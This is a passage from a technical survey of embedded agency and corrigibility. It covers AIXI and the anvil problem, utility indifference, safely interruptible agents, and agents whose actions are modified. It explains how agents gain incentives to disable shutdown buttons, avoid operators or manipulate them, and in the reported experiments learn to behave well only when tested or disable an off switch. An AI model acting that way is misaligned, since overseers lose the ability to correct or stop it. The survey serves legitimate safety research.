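The claim that AIXI has no hypothesis of its own destruction is false if taken literally. Cole Wyeth pointed out in a comment on Bensinger's post that AIXI's hypotheses include the programs that stop producing output. Martin and colleagues base their estimate of the chance of death on these programs. One of them might simulate the laboratory until the anvil lands and then search endlessly for the camera's next signal.

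AIXI also doesn't need a program that goes silent, because a reward of 0 forever has the same value to it. A commenter called V_V described programs that obey AIXI's next action, ignore all its later ones, and let a subroutine act instead. If the anvil damages the subroutine, the rewards fall. Such a program can also represent an anvil that only damages the computer and leaves a less intelligent agent running. AIXI's formula still takes the maximum over its later actions, but this makes no difference because the program gives the same result for all of them.

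Bensinger answers that a halting program is closer to a prediction that everything will end than to one that the laboratory will carry on without AIXI. Another commenter, Cyan, objected that a program can simulate the whole world, including times when the computer no longer exists, even though it outputs only percepts. Bensinger grants that AIXI can consider every physical hypothesis but says it lacks "indexical" ones, which would identify some part of the world as AIXI itself. AIXI is also missing from its own hypotheses in a more technical sense, because they are all computable and it is not.

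This narrower claim is correct, but it doesn't settle whether AIXI will leave the rope alone. To do so, AIXI needs to predict only that its rewards will stop when the anvil hits a certain box. It doesn't need a complete model of what the box computes, or to identify the box as itself.

### Whether experience can make these hypotheses likely

Bensinger's main argument against programs that halt is that they are longer. Compared with a program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen and then continues, a version that halts when the anvil falls needs an extra instruction, and every extra bit halves its weight. AIXI has never seen the instruction take effect, so nothing in its history makes up for the lower weight. If these were the only two programs, AIXI would leave the rope alone only if the halting program was no more than about 2.3 bits longer. If it was 20 bits longer, p would be about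 one in a million.

Xia proposes adding a special "DEATH" symbol to the percepts and deleting every program that outputs anything else after it. Bensinger replies that AIXI would have no more reason to expect this symbol than to expect the word "PINEAPPLE" after a series of numbers. Xia also points out that a predictor that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 may well expect 2 and then endless zeros. Bensinger responds that AIXI's real history is much less tidy, and that every run of low rewards in it has eventually ended.

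Cyan countered that once AIXI has learned what anvils do to computers, the program in which its percepts carry on normally is the longer one, because it needs extra bits to make an exception for one particular computer. A third commenter, itaibn0, replied that every program AIXI gives serious weight already singles out that computer, since the program must specify which of the world's signals to output as percepts.

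The two points are compatible, and together they make the answer depend on how the program finds those signals. A program whose rule is "output the voltage at this point in the cable" outputs zeros after the anvil falls, while one whose rule is "find the next picture from this camera and output it" searches forever. Neither contains an added instruction to halt, and a program that gave AIXI a clearer view after the crash would have to get the pictures from somewhere else. Bensinger's argument shows that adding an ending to a program takes extra bits, but not that the shortest program in which AIXI survives is shorter than the shortest one in which it doesn't. Wyeth's comment also allows that silence could sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis.

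Direct experience can't settle the matter. As with the cliff, programs that differ only in what they predict after the cut keep their relative weights as long as AIXI leaves the rope alone. People haven't experienced their own deaths either, but Bensinger says they can learn from what happens to others. He thinks of himself as one mind among many, so when he sees others die or suffer brain damage, he can draw conclusions about a class that includes him. AIXI can't make this inference, because it would treat the sight of a crushed twin as just another percept.

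Two proposals in the comments try to give AIXI this kind of evidence:

- A commenter called matheist imagined several computable versions of AIXI in one room, with mirrors, and with cables through which each could read the others' percepts. When an anvil hits one machine, the others read garbage from it. The shortest explanation of a machine's own percepts might then be a single rule that covers every machine in the room.
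- The commenter itaibn0 imagined one AIXI agent running on several machines in different places. It could lose a machine, survive, and learn that it no longer sees or acts there.

Suppose the second agent has five machines that earn 0.1 each. Three anvils have destroyed three of them, reducing its reward from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.3 and then 0.2. A simple rule that fits this history predicts a reward of 0 once the last two machines are gone. The agent has never experienced total destruction, but it has good evidence of how much reward each anvil removes, and AIXI's prior is well suited to extending simple patterns.

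Bensinger objects that AIXI's mistakes would come from a bias in its prior, whereas its defenders present it as a universal standard that errs only for lack of data. He doesn't expect any agent to be right about everything, but he takes the fact that people don't drop anvils on their heads as a sign that a better prior exists. Cyan replies that his own children would have made that kind of mistake if their parents had not watched them.

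### Warnings and small injuries

Xia's practical reply is to train AIXI before exposing it to anything that could destroy it. A human trainer could lower its reward whenever it did something dangerous, and lower it further as the danger got closer. Bensinger objects that AIXI would then learn to predict the trainer's reactions, which are a poor guide to dangers the trainer does not recognise.

The size of the punishment is another difficulty. Suppose AIXI gives probability q to a hidden prize that would raise its reward to 1 a step once it cuts the rope. Its trainer has always punished it for reaching towards the rope with a reward of 0 for one step, after which its reward went back to 0.5. Leaving the rope alone is still worth 5. Cutting it is worth

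9q + 4.5(1 − q) = 4.5 + 4.5q,

so AIXI cuts the rope once q exceeds 1/9. If it understood that it would get no further reward unless the prize was real, cutting would be worth only 9q, and q would have to exceed 5/9. To deter AIXI as strongly as a fear of death would, the expected punishment has to be about as large as all the reward the agent could still earn, as Bensinger also concludes.

AIXI may also notice that punishments come only when the trainer's hand is near the button. When the trainer leaves the room, cutting the rope is worth 10q + 5(1 − q), which is more than 5 for any q above 0.

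AIXI can learn better from small injuries, because they can reduce its reward without anyone pressing a button. Xia suggests sticking a magnet to one of AIXI's fuses so that it can see its right arm slow down. After enough of these experiments, it would have an accurate model of how its hardware affects its behaviour. Bensinger's reply is strongest for injuries to memory, since AIXI learns nothing from an injury that it forgets as a result.

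Wyeth, who discussed the problem with Hutter, reports that Hutter thinks it will not matter in practice. An agent with a camera sees its own hand holding the pen and can read what it writes, and it forms a model of its hardware from such observations. Wyeth makes an exception for the part that produces and stores the agent's actions, which weakens the argument because that is the part the anvil would destroy.

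Another commenter, dankane, suggested how AIXI might learn about that part too. It could discover a large computer whose outputs always match its own actions, and test the connection by making a trivial change to the computer. It would then expect to lose all influence over the world if the computer broke. If it received a reward of only 0.1 a step without that influence, cutting the rope would be worth 1, so AIXI would not cut it.

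Bensinger accepts most of this account but says that AIXI would regard the computer as a tool. It might expect to go on acting by other means, perhaps more powerfully once its clumsy body was gone. He compares it to people who think that brain damage impairs the mind but that death frees it. V_V observed that religious people still wear helmets where heavy objects might fall on them, despite such beliefs.

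### The value of being crushed

AIXI assigns value 0 to any future after its percepts end, so if its rewards are positive, the anvil problem depends only on p.

The designers may still disagree with the value of 0 that AIXI assigns to the end of its percepts. V_V gave the example of an agent that could save the Earth by crashing its spaceship into an asteroid. AIXI expects no reward after the crash, whether or not the Earth survives, so it refuses if it can collect any reward by staying alive.

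The commenter jimrandomh attributed the problem to utility functions that score only sensor input. If the function instead scored a model of the world, as Hibbard's does, the agent could find itself in that model and predict what the anvil would do to it. The remaining problem would be to define the right function. Another commenter, Houshalter, doubted in reply that anyone knows how to write a program that finds a copy of itself in its model of the universe.

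A designer could avoid that search by naming the computer in advance. A commenter, christopherj, proposed multiplying the agent's utility by zero if a certain computer stopped working. The agent would then act as if it were terrified of death, even if it had no concept of death. It would have to learn what anvils do to computers, which it could observe in other computers, whereas it could never observe the end of its own percepts. Like the survival agent, however, such an agent would not improve itself, as one reply pointed out.

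### Treating actions as part of the world

Bensinger proposes a new prior that would favour simple worlds combined with simple "bridge" rules for how the agent's experiences arise inside them. He concedes that nobody has shown mathematically that this works better. *Embedded Agency* describes a similar structure but questions whether it is the right one, since babies do not seem to learn that way.

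Wyeth and Hutter tried something more direct in their paper on embeddedness failures. In the variant they call joint AIXI, each program outputs the whole sequence of actions and percepts instead of taking the actions as input, so the same rules can explain both. The agent predicts its next percept e, after history h and action a, by dividing two probabilities from this joint distribution:

P(e | ha) = P(hae) / P(ha).

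Researchers had usually assumed that this agent would fail, but nobody appears to have analysed it in detail.

The agent's own actions now count as evidence, because a program gains weight when it predicts them. Suppose joint AIXI thinks it equally likely that its computer has a sturdy case, which would survive the anvil, or a fragile one. The programs with a sturdy case output "cut the rope" half the time, while those with a fragile case do so only one time in twenty. After a cut, the probability of a fragile case is therefore

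0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) = 1/11.

Joint AIXI values cutting at 6 × 10/11, or 5.45, and cuts the rope. Standard AIXI still puts the probability at 1/2, values cutting at 3, and leaves the rope alone. Joint AIXI treats its own choice as evidence that its case is strong, although the choice does not strengthen the case. Wyeth and Hutter describe this reasoning as a form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world.

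A related difficulty is that an agent certain it will not cut the rope cannot calculate the value of cutting it, because conditioning on an event with probability 0 means dividing zero by zero. *Embedded Agency* describes a case that is harder to repair, in which an agent choosing between $5 and $10 looks for a proof about which choice pays more. The agent can prove that taking the $10 would yield nothing, and so take the $5. The proof is valid only because the agent never takes the $10, and a false condition implies anything.

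In the anvil example, modelling its own actions makes joint AIXI worse than standard AIXI at foreseeing its destruction. This follows from joint AIXI's definition but goes beyond the paper's theorems. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the anvil will crush the computer immediately after the camera records the falling rope. The fatal programs output that last percept, with its reward of 0.6, and then no further action. Joint AIXI values the future by calculating what would follow each possible next action, so a program that outputs no next action drops out of the calculation. Only the harmless 10% remains, and the agent values cutting the rope at 0.6 + 5.4 = 6. Standard AIXI supplies the next action itself and counts the missing percept after it as no further reward, so it values cutting the rope at 0.6 + 0.1 × 5.4 = 1.14.

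### Which failures Wyeth and Hutter prove

The theorems are about prediction. For example, an agent might live in a world where it has two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward always equals the action. If the program for this world is 10 bits long, AIXI's mixture gives the full sequence of correct rewards a probability of at least about 2⁻¹⁰, however long the agent lives and whatever it does. This minimum limits how often AIXI's predictions can be badly wrong.

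Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI has no such minimum, since for some infinite sequence of actions the probability it gives to the correct rewards falls towards 0 (Theorem 7). Many small errors are enough to cause this, because the probabilities multiply. If it gave the correct reward a probability of only 0.9 on a hundred occasions, the product would already be below 0.00003. The theorem adapts a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about a sequence in which every second bit copies the one before. Although a person would spot this pattern at once, the universal distribution can keep failing to predict the copied bits with confidence.

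A partial fix is Solomonoff normalisation, which lets the agent learn to predict any deterministic world correctly, whatever actions it takes (Theorem 11).

Together, the two results show that joint AIXI's error lies mainly in missing probability. Suppose it gives the right reward a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.001. Normalising raises the 0.6 to 0.998, so almost all of the shortfall from 1 was missing probability. In the copying world, the normalised predictions approach certainty but the original ones do not, so the missing probability does not shrink to zero. If we interpret it as the chance of death, joint AIXI can keep assigning some probability to its own death in a perfectly safe world, whereas standard AIXI's estimate falls to zero.

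But normalisation also removes the missing probability in worlds that really are dangerous. A normalised agent can no longer expect its percepts to end, though it can still expect a dead wire that reads 0. Theorem 11 covers only histories with infinitely many percepts, so it gives no guarantee for an agent whose percepts end when it cuts the rope.

The negative result assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter make this assumption because joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so they have no useful guarantee about which actions it will take. The harmful sequences cannot be computable, and joint AIXI may never produce one, so it remains open whether it behaves well in reasonable worlds. Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that normalisation is enough for worlds that involve chance, but they do not settle the question. None of their theorems shows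 that AIXI or joint AIXI would drop an anvil on itself.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Another response is to give AIXI hypotheses that can include AIXI itself. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Where a definite answer would create a contradiction, it answers at random. A version of AIXI that uses such an oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself, so an accurate model of the computer under the anvil can be one of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, though it still requires unlimited computation. It resolves Bensinger's complaint that AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses, but it does not by itself give a high probability to the hypotheses in which AIXI is destroyed.

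Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, study Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Self-AIXI predicts its later actions from what it has done so far, rather than assuming that it will always choose the best action. It then picks the action that is best given those predictions.

This lets Self-AIXI represent damage to its own decision-making. Suppose it assigns probability 1/2 to the anvil turning it into a simpleton that earns 0.1 a step. It then values cutting the rope at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 and leaves the rope alone. If the world still responded normally to actions, AIXI's formula would give 6, the same mistake the original recursion makes in a world with write access.

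Self-AIXI has trouble learning that probability, however. It keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the world, and it updates its beliefs about its policy only on its own actions. If it sees an anvil wreck another machine, it learns about anvils but not about its own future choices. Catt and colleagues prove that its performance converges to AIXI's if its policy is among those it considers and a further condition holds, which they find plausible but have not proved. In their setting the same rule chooses every action, so the proof does not cover a world that overwrites the rule. They refer readers to Orseau and Ring for agents contained in their environments.

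*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that has no model of its environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action over a fixed horizon and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. If an action kills the agent, it never receives a completed total to learn from. The agent also acts at random with a small probability. If that probability is 0.01 and cutting the rope is one of two actions, each step carries a 1 in 200 chance that the agent cuts the rope at random, even if it predicts that this is the worse choice. Its chance of leaving the rope uncut for 1,000 steps is then about 0.7%.

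Meulemans and colleagues remove the separation that limits Self-AIXI. Their agents consider whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, so evidence about the world can also be evidence about the agent. A simplicity prior favours universes in which agents resemble one another. For example, a universe containing two unrelated 1,000-bit machines takes about 2,000 bits to describe, while one containing two copies of the same machine takes only slightly more than 1,000. An agent that noticed the resemblance could expect an anvil to do to it whatever it does to a similar agent. Bensinger says people can make this inference and AIXI cannot.

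Meulemans and colleagues use this reasoning to explain cooperation. In their main example, two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate, and each takes its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. Meulemans and colleagues do not apply this reasoning to damage, and they state that their criteria for a theory of embedded agents leave out cases where the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy.

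## Agents that are interrupted or whose actions are altered

An operator can interrupt an agent by pressing a stop button or taking over the controls, without rewriting its code or cutting off its percepts, and can hand control back later. During the interruption, other actions replace the ones the agent chose, but its program stays intact and keeps learning. The operator will usually want the agent to be indifferent to interruptions, because otherwise it has a reason to disable the button if it loses by them, or to press it if it gains. In the lock example, the agent is indifferent only if the replacement code happens to earn as much as the original. Researchers have tried to design agents to be indifferent, first by adjusting the agent's utility function and then by choosing how it learns.

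### Compensating an agent for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully knows and a guard ready to detonate explosives if it misbehaves. The detonator alone does not make the AI safe, because the AI can try to take control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong therefore proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives are detonated.

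Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked out a version of this for a shutdown button. They call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its makers regard as corrections. In their model the agent takes one action, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a final action. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent

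- shuts down if they press the button
- has no reason to prevent them from pressing it
- has no reason to press it or get it pressed
- builds successors and subsystems only if these obey the button too
- otherwise maximises U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_S if the programmers press the button and U_N if they don't. Suppose normal work is worth 8, shutting down is worth 3, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.4. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. If it can disable the button and lose only 1 unit of utility by doing so, it expects 7, so it disables the button. Making shutdown more attractive can instead lead the agent to seek shutdown. If shutting down is worth 12, the agent expects 9.6 from leaving the button alone and 12 from making sure that someone presses it. It then resembles the death-seeking agent that Martin and colleagues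 proposed as a tripwire. Soares and colleagues warn that if such an agent can't reach the button, it might deliberately do harm to make the programmers press it.

Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 8 would remove both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects changed. An agent that won a lottery would have more to lose from shutdown than before. Soares and colleagues therefore add a compensating term to U_S that depends on the agent's first action a:

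f(a) = E[U_N | button not pressed, a] − E[U_S | button pressed, a].

The first part adds the utility the agent would have expected from normal work, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. In the example, f is 8 − 3 = 5, so a shutdown is worth 3 + 5 = 8, the same as carrying on. Disabling the button would now lower the agent's expected utility from 8 to 7. If shutting down were worth 12, f would be −4 and the total would again be 8.

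The agent still shuts down when the programmers press the button, because f is fixed by then. If refusing to shut down scores 0 under U_S, the agent compares 3 + 5 for shutting down with 0 + 5 for refusing. A similar term in the lock example would raise s, the average utility of a step on which the replacement runs, to r, the average for the original code. The lock would then be worth 3.6 × 0 = 0, so the agent would give up nothing for it.

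### Two failures of compensation

The compensating term makes the agent's expected utility always equal its expected U_N given that nobody presses the button. The agent therefore chooses its first action as a U_N-maximiser would if it were sure that nobody would press the button. Soares and colleagues trace two failures to this.

The agent has no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists a wish to preserve the switch among the method's goals, even for an agent that can modify itself. But suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines respond to the shutdown button would reduce the value of normal work by 0.01. If they respond, normal work is worth 7.99 and shutdown is worth 3, so the compensation f is 4.99 and the agent expects 7.99. If they don't, normal work is worth 8. A shutdown in which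 the machines keep running might be worth −1,000, but f rises to 1,008 and the agent expects 8, so it leaves the feature out. The compensation grows to match the harm in a shutdown, however large, so the agent won't accept even the smallest loss to prevent that harm (Theorem 6).

The agent can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given an unpressed button would be 10, and the compensation would make a shutdown worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the coin will still land tails half the time.

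By the same calculation, the agent would prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100 to a guaranteed 8, provided it could arrange a shutdown after every loss. It would also want to remove anything that triggers a shutdown after good news. If an existing arm pressed the button on heads, the agent would value its situation at 0 and could raise that to 5 by removing the arm. Programmers who would shut the agent down after seeing it achieve something it considers excellent have the same effect as that arm, so the agent has a reason to change their minds.

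Soares and colleagues compare this second failure with evidential decision theory, which leads joint AIXI to treat its own choice as evidence that its situation is good. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix it, since the compensation would then depend on what would have happened if the button had not been pressed, rather than on what an unpressed button indicates. They expect the first failure to be harder to fix, because the method works by compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown. They say that Armstrong's own version avoids the first failure but still makes the agent act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

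They also doubt that designers could fix the problem by penalizing tampering. An agent that gains by tampering would look for a way that the penalty didn't cover, and they would rather avoid running that search than rely on it to fail. It is also unclear how many resources an agent should devote to keeping its button working. An agent that had to keep it working no matter what might use up its resources checking the button again and again.

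### Interruptions as the agent's own actions

*Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* (Armstrong, 2016) distinguishes corrigibility from interruptibility. In this paper, corrigibility means that the agent seeks neither to avoid nor to cause a change to its values. Interruptibility concerns changes to the agent's actions, and means that its policy approaches the one that would be best if no further interruptions occurred.

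*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) introduces interruptibility with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, an operator shuts it down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Outdoor work therefore gives an average reward of 0.5, ignoring the unrewarded step of going out, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The reward function is correct, but the operator's interventions change the task the robot learns.

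Suppose a delivery robot can take a long route, which is always worth 7, or a short route, which is worth 10 but passes a checkpoint where an operator stops the robot half the time. A stopped trip is worth 0. A learner that includes stopped trips in its estimates values the short route at 5, so it takes the long one. If it ignored those trips, it would value the short route at 10 and take it. It would then earn less on average, but it wouldn't learn to avoid supervision.

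Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data, to make it ignore them, is likely to introduce a bias of its own. If operators stop the robot mainly when a trip is about to go wrong, most of the remaining trips are successful, and the robot learns to take more risks. The agent with the coin deliberately leaves out failures in the same way.

Their solution is to leave the robot's observations alone and temporarily replace its behaviour, so that it seems to have decided on its own to act differently. An interruption scheme has three parts: a function I(h), between 0 and 1, that indicates whether to interrupt after history h, a substitute policy π^INT to follow during the interruption, and a cap θ. If the agent's own policy is π, the probability that it takes action a is

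θ · I(h) · π^INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h).

The cap exists because an agent that always had to stop at the checkpoint could never learn what lies beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong explain that I and θ belong to the agent and determine whether it obeys once someone has pressed the button, not how often someone presses it. A cap of 0.9 therefore means that the button fails one time in ten. The cap has to rise towards 1 as the agent learns. In one schedule they prove sufficient for simple learners, the failure rate is a constant divided by the square root of the number of visits to a state. If the constant is 1, the button fails on 10% of presses at the hundredth visit and on 1% at the ten-thousandth.

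A policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π^INT, some schedule of caps rising to 1 satisfies the following condition. Suppose interruptions ended at some point in the interrupted agent's actual history. As that point moves later, the value of the agent's own policy from then on must approach the best value any policy could attain without interruptions. Like asymptotic optimality, the property has a strong form and a weak one.

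The robot that takes the long route fails this test. If the operator went home, the best policy would earn 10 and the robot's would earn 7, and this gap would never close. Orseau and Armstrong prove the general point (Theorem 8) with an example in which the values are closer together. The best policy without interruptions is worth 2, but it is worth at most 1.75 when the agent has to stop at least half the time. A policy that avoids the place where interruptions happen is worth 1.8. The best policy for an agent that expects interruptions is therefore to avoid them, and that policy is not safely interruptible.

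### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether an ordinary learning program passes the test can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of which is the total future reward that the program expects after taking action a in state s. After each step, Q-learning moves the relevant estimate part of the way towards what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)].

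Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. Sarsa uses the same rule but replaces the maximum with Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

At the checkpoint the robot can either continue, which is worth 10, or stop, which is worth 0, and the operator forces it to stop half the time. Both programs learn those two values correctly, but they value the short route to the checkpoint differently. Suppose the current estimate for that route is 8, the learning rate is 0.1, and there is no discounting. If the robot gets through, both programs raise the estimate to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2. If the operator stops the robot, Sarsa lowers the estimate to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. Q-learning still raises it to 8.2, because it uses the value of the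 best action at the checkpoint, which is continuing, even when the robot didn't take it. In the long run Sarsa's estimate settles around 5 and Q-learning's around 10.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense (Theorem 14) and that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense (Theorem 15). Their modified version of Sarsa, Safe Sarsa, is safely interruptible in the strong sense (Theorem 17). In its update, Safe Sarsa draws the action a′ from its own policy, as though no interruption had occurred. At the checkpoint that policy is to continue, apart from occasional exploration that fades with time, so its estimate for the short route also approaches 10.

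Q-learning's maximum is based on the assumption that later choices will be good whatever happens to the agent, as is the maximum that Ring and Orseau replaced to get equation 4. This assumption is useful to an operator who wants to be able to interrupt the agent.

The theorems require a finite world in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, and in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes death, permanent damage and every other trap. The agent must also try each action in each state infinitely often despite the interruptions. The results describe only the eventual outcome of learning, so a robot that has so far stopped by chance on most of its attempts to explore the checkpoint may take the long route for some time.

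### A universal agent that can be interrupted

Orseau and Armstrong describe an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment and is still safely interruptible in the weak sense (Theorem 18). They offer it as a counterexample to some writers' earlier argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent would resist shutdown because it would expect to lose reward.

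The agent is based on one that Lattimore and Hutter designed in 2011, not on AIXI, which fails even the weak standard of asymptotic optimality. Lattimore and Hutter's agent has a fixed list of possible environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. From time to time it also acts at random for about log t steps, where t is the current step, to find out whether that environment is the wrong one.

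Interruptions can make this exploration fail. Suppose the agent can rule out a wrong environment only by taking three particular actions in a row, and the operator always wants to interrupt. If the probability of interruption is capped at 1 − 1/log t, the chance of three steps without an interruption is 1/(log t)³. In the original design, the agent starts exploring at step t with probability 1/t. The sum of 1/t × 1/(log t)³ over all steps is finite, so the agent might never complete the test and could believe in the wrong environment forever. Orseau and Armstrong raise the probability of starting to explore to about 1/(2√t). The sum is then infinite, and the agent completes the test infinitely often with probability 1.

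The guarantee takes hold slowly. Under the schedule in the theorem, the button still fails on about 7% of presses at step one million, and the failure rate would not fall to 1% until around step 10⁴³. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the cap could rise faster. The agent must also keep exploring at random forever, which takes up about 0.7% of its time around step one million. Cohen and colleagues later showed that such exploration eventually leads the agent to take a fatal action if one stays within reach. Safe interruptibility does not rule this out because, like asymptotic optimality, it depends only on how well the agent does from its current history.

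Safe interruptibility shares the first failure of utility indifference. A learner that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to look after the equipment for interrupting it. A Q-learning robot that could sell its stop button for a reward of 0.1 would sell it. The robot also wouldn't prepare for an interruption it could foresee. If operators switch a machine off for an hour at two o'clock every night, Orseau and Armstrong would want it to finish or secure its work beforehand. They think this might need a completely different solution.

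### When the change depends on the whole policy

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend the analysis from interruptions to any rule that alters an agent's actions. The standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. Langlois and Everitt add a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a actually occurs in state s if the agent's policy is π, and call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. This model covers stop buttons, lists of forbidden actions, faulty motors and errors from compressing a policy to fit on smaller hardware.

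Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the agent and intervenes in one situation because of what the agent would do in another. The agent chooses without first seeing the alteration. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model's diagram to make this clear, since the original could suggest that the decision depends on the outcome of the modification.

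In an ordinary decision process, an agent gets the same policy whether it searches directly for the policy with the most reward, solves Q-learning's equations or solves Sarsa's. With altered actions these methods come apart:

- **Q-learning** converges to the values of the unmodified world, so its preferred policy is the one that would be best if nothing altered its actions (Theorem 6).
- **Virtual Sarsa**, which uses the same repair as Safe Sarsa, converges to the same values (Theorem 7).
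- **Empirical Sarsa**, the ordinary kind, allows for alterations at later steps but not for an alteration of the action it is choosing now. It converges if its equations have a solution (Theorem 8).
- **Direct search** for the most rewarding policy, as in evolution strategies, aims at the best policy for the world as modified (Proposition 1). It allows for every alteration, including those that depend on the form of the policy itself.

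Empirical Sarsa's equations may have no solution if the alteration depends on how likely the policy is to choose an action. In one example from Langlois and Everitt, an action is worth at least 2.8 as long as the policy doesn't choose it with certainty, and the best alternative is worth 2. Once the policy does choose it with certainty, a different action replaces it at the next step. The first action's value then drops to −0.8, so the learner switches to preferring the alternative.

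Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can work against an alteration. It may steer towards situations where it has more freedom, as the delivery robot does by taking the long route. It may also shape its policy to avoid triggering the alteration, for example by making it look harmless to an inspector. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have no incentive to do either. Empirical Sarsa has an incentive to do the first, and direct search has an incentive to do both.

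These results show that whether a learner avoids interruptions depends on whether its estimate of the future uses the actions that actually occurred. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) explained the difference by whether the learner is "off-policy" or "on-policy". Q-learning is off-policy because it can learn about one policy while following another, and Sarsa is on-policy because it learns about the policy it follows. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample to this explanation, since it is on-policy but ignores interruptions.

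### Experiments with supervisors and off switches

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which a supervisor tests the agent in simulation. The agent first chooses between a simulated task and the real one, but one time in ten it gets the task it didn't choose. In either task it can do the work properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Proper work earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent reaches the real task, the supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real agent abort, which gives a reward of −3.

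They trained each learner 100 times for ten million steps, and every run of a given learner ended with the same policy. The last column of the table follows from the rewards and the one-in-ten switch.

| Policy | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
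| Evolution strategies | Real | Works properly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| What the supervisor wants | Real | Works properly | Works properly | 1.8 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa behave as if there were no supervisor, and the supervisor catches them almost every time. Empirical Sarsa accounts for the supervisor stopping it in the real task, so it retreats to the simulated one. Evolution strategies find the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave well only when tested. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor. None of the four does what the supervisor wants, and ignoring supervision does not correct the reward function.

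The learners also behave differently on the off-switch task from Leike and colleagues. An agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 and loses 1 for every step. The direct path runs through a cell that, half the time, freezes the agent until the episode ends at step 100. A detour crosses a button that turns the freezing off. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the returns as 42 for an uninterrupted trip by the direct path and 38 for the detour. A learner that ignores the freezing compares 42 with 38 and takes the direct path. A learner that counts the freezing values the direct path at (42 − 100)/2 = −29, so it takes the detour and presses the button.

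Leike and colleagues trained two deep-learning agents on this task, each for a million steps. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, did not. They ran each agent with 20 random seeds and left out the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C was unstable. In the small tables of Langlois and Everitt, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch working, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. (The paper reports 10 runs for each learner in one place and 15 in another, and some Virtual Sarsa runs went back and forth between the two strategies.)

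Rainbow's indifference depended on how the program recorded an interruption. When the freezing cell changed Rainbow's move from "left" to "up", the program had to learn from "up", and Leike and colleagues had to change their code to make it do so. In the delivery robot's case, Q-learning still values continuing at 10 if the log records an interruption as "stop, reward 0". Recording it as "continue, reward 0" counts the operator's stops as failures of the robot's own action, which lowers that value to 5, and even Q-learning then takes the long route.

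The theorems do not settle how every common method behaves. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one of these, REINFORCE, in a game with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, where the environment alters the agent's choices to favour actions its policy makes unlikely. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the best action and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to put most of their weight on the worst action, so that the environment would give them the best one, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE chose the best and middle actions almost equally often and averaged −0.54. It therefore neither ignored the alteration nor adapted to it successfully, and Langlois and Everitt leave its behaviour for later work.

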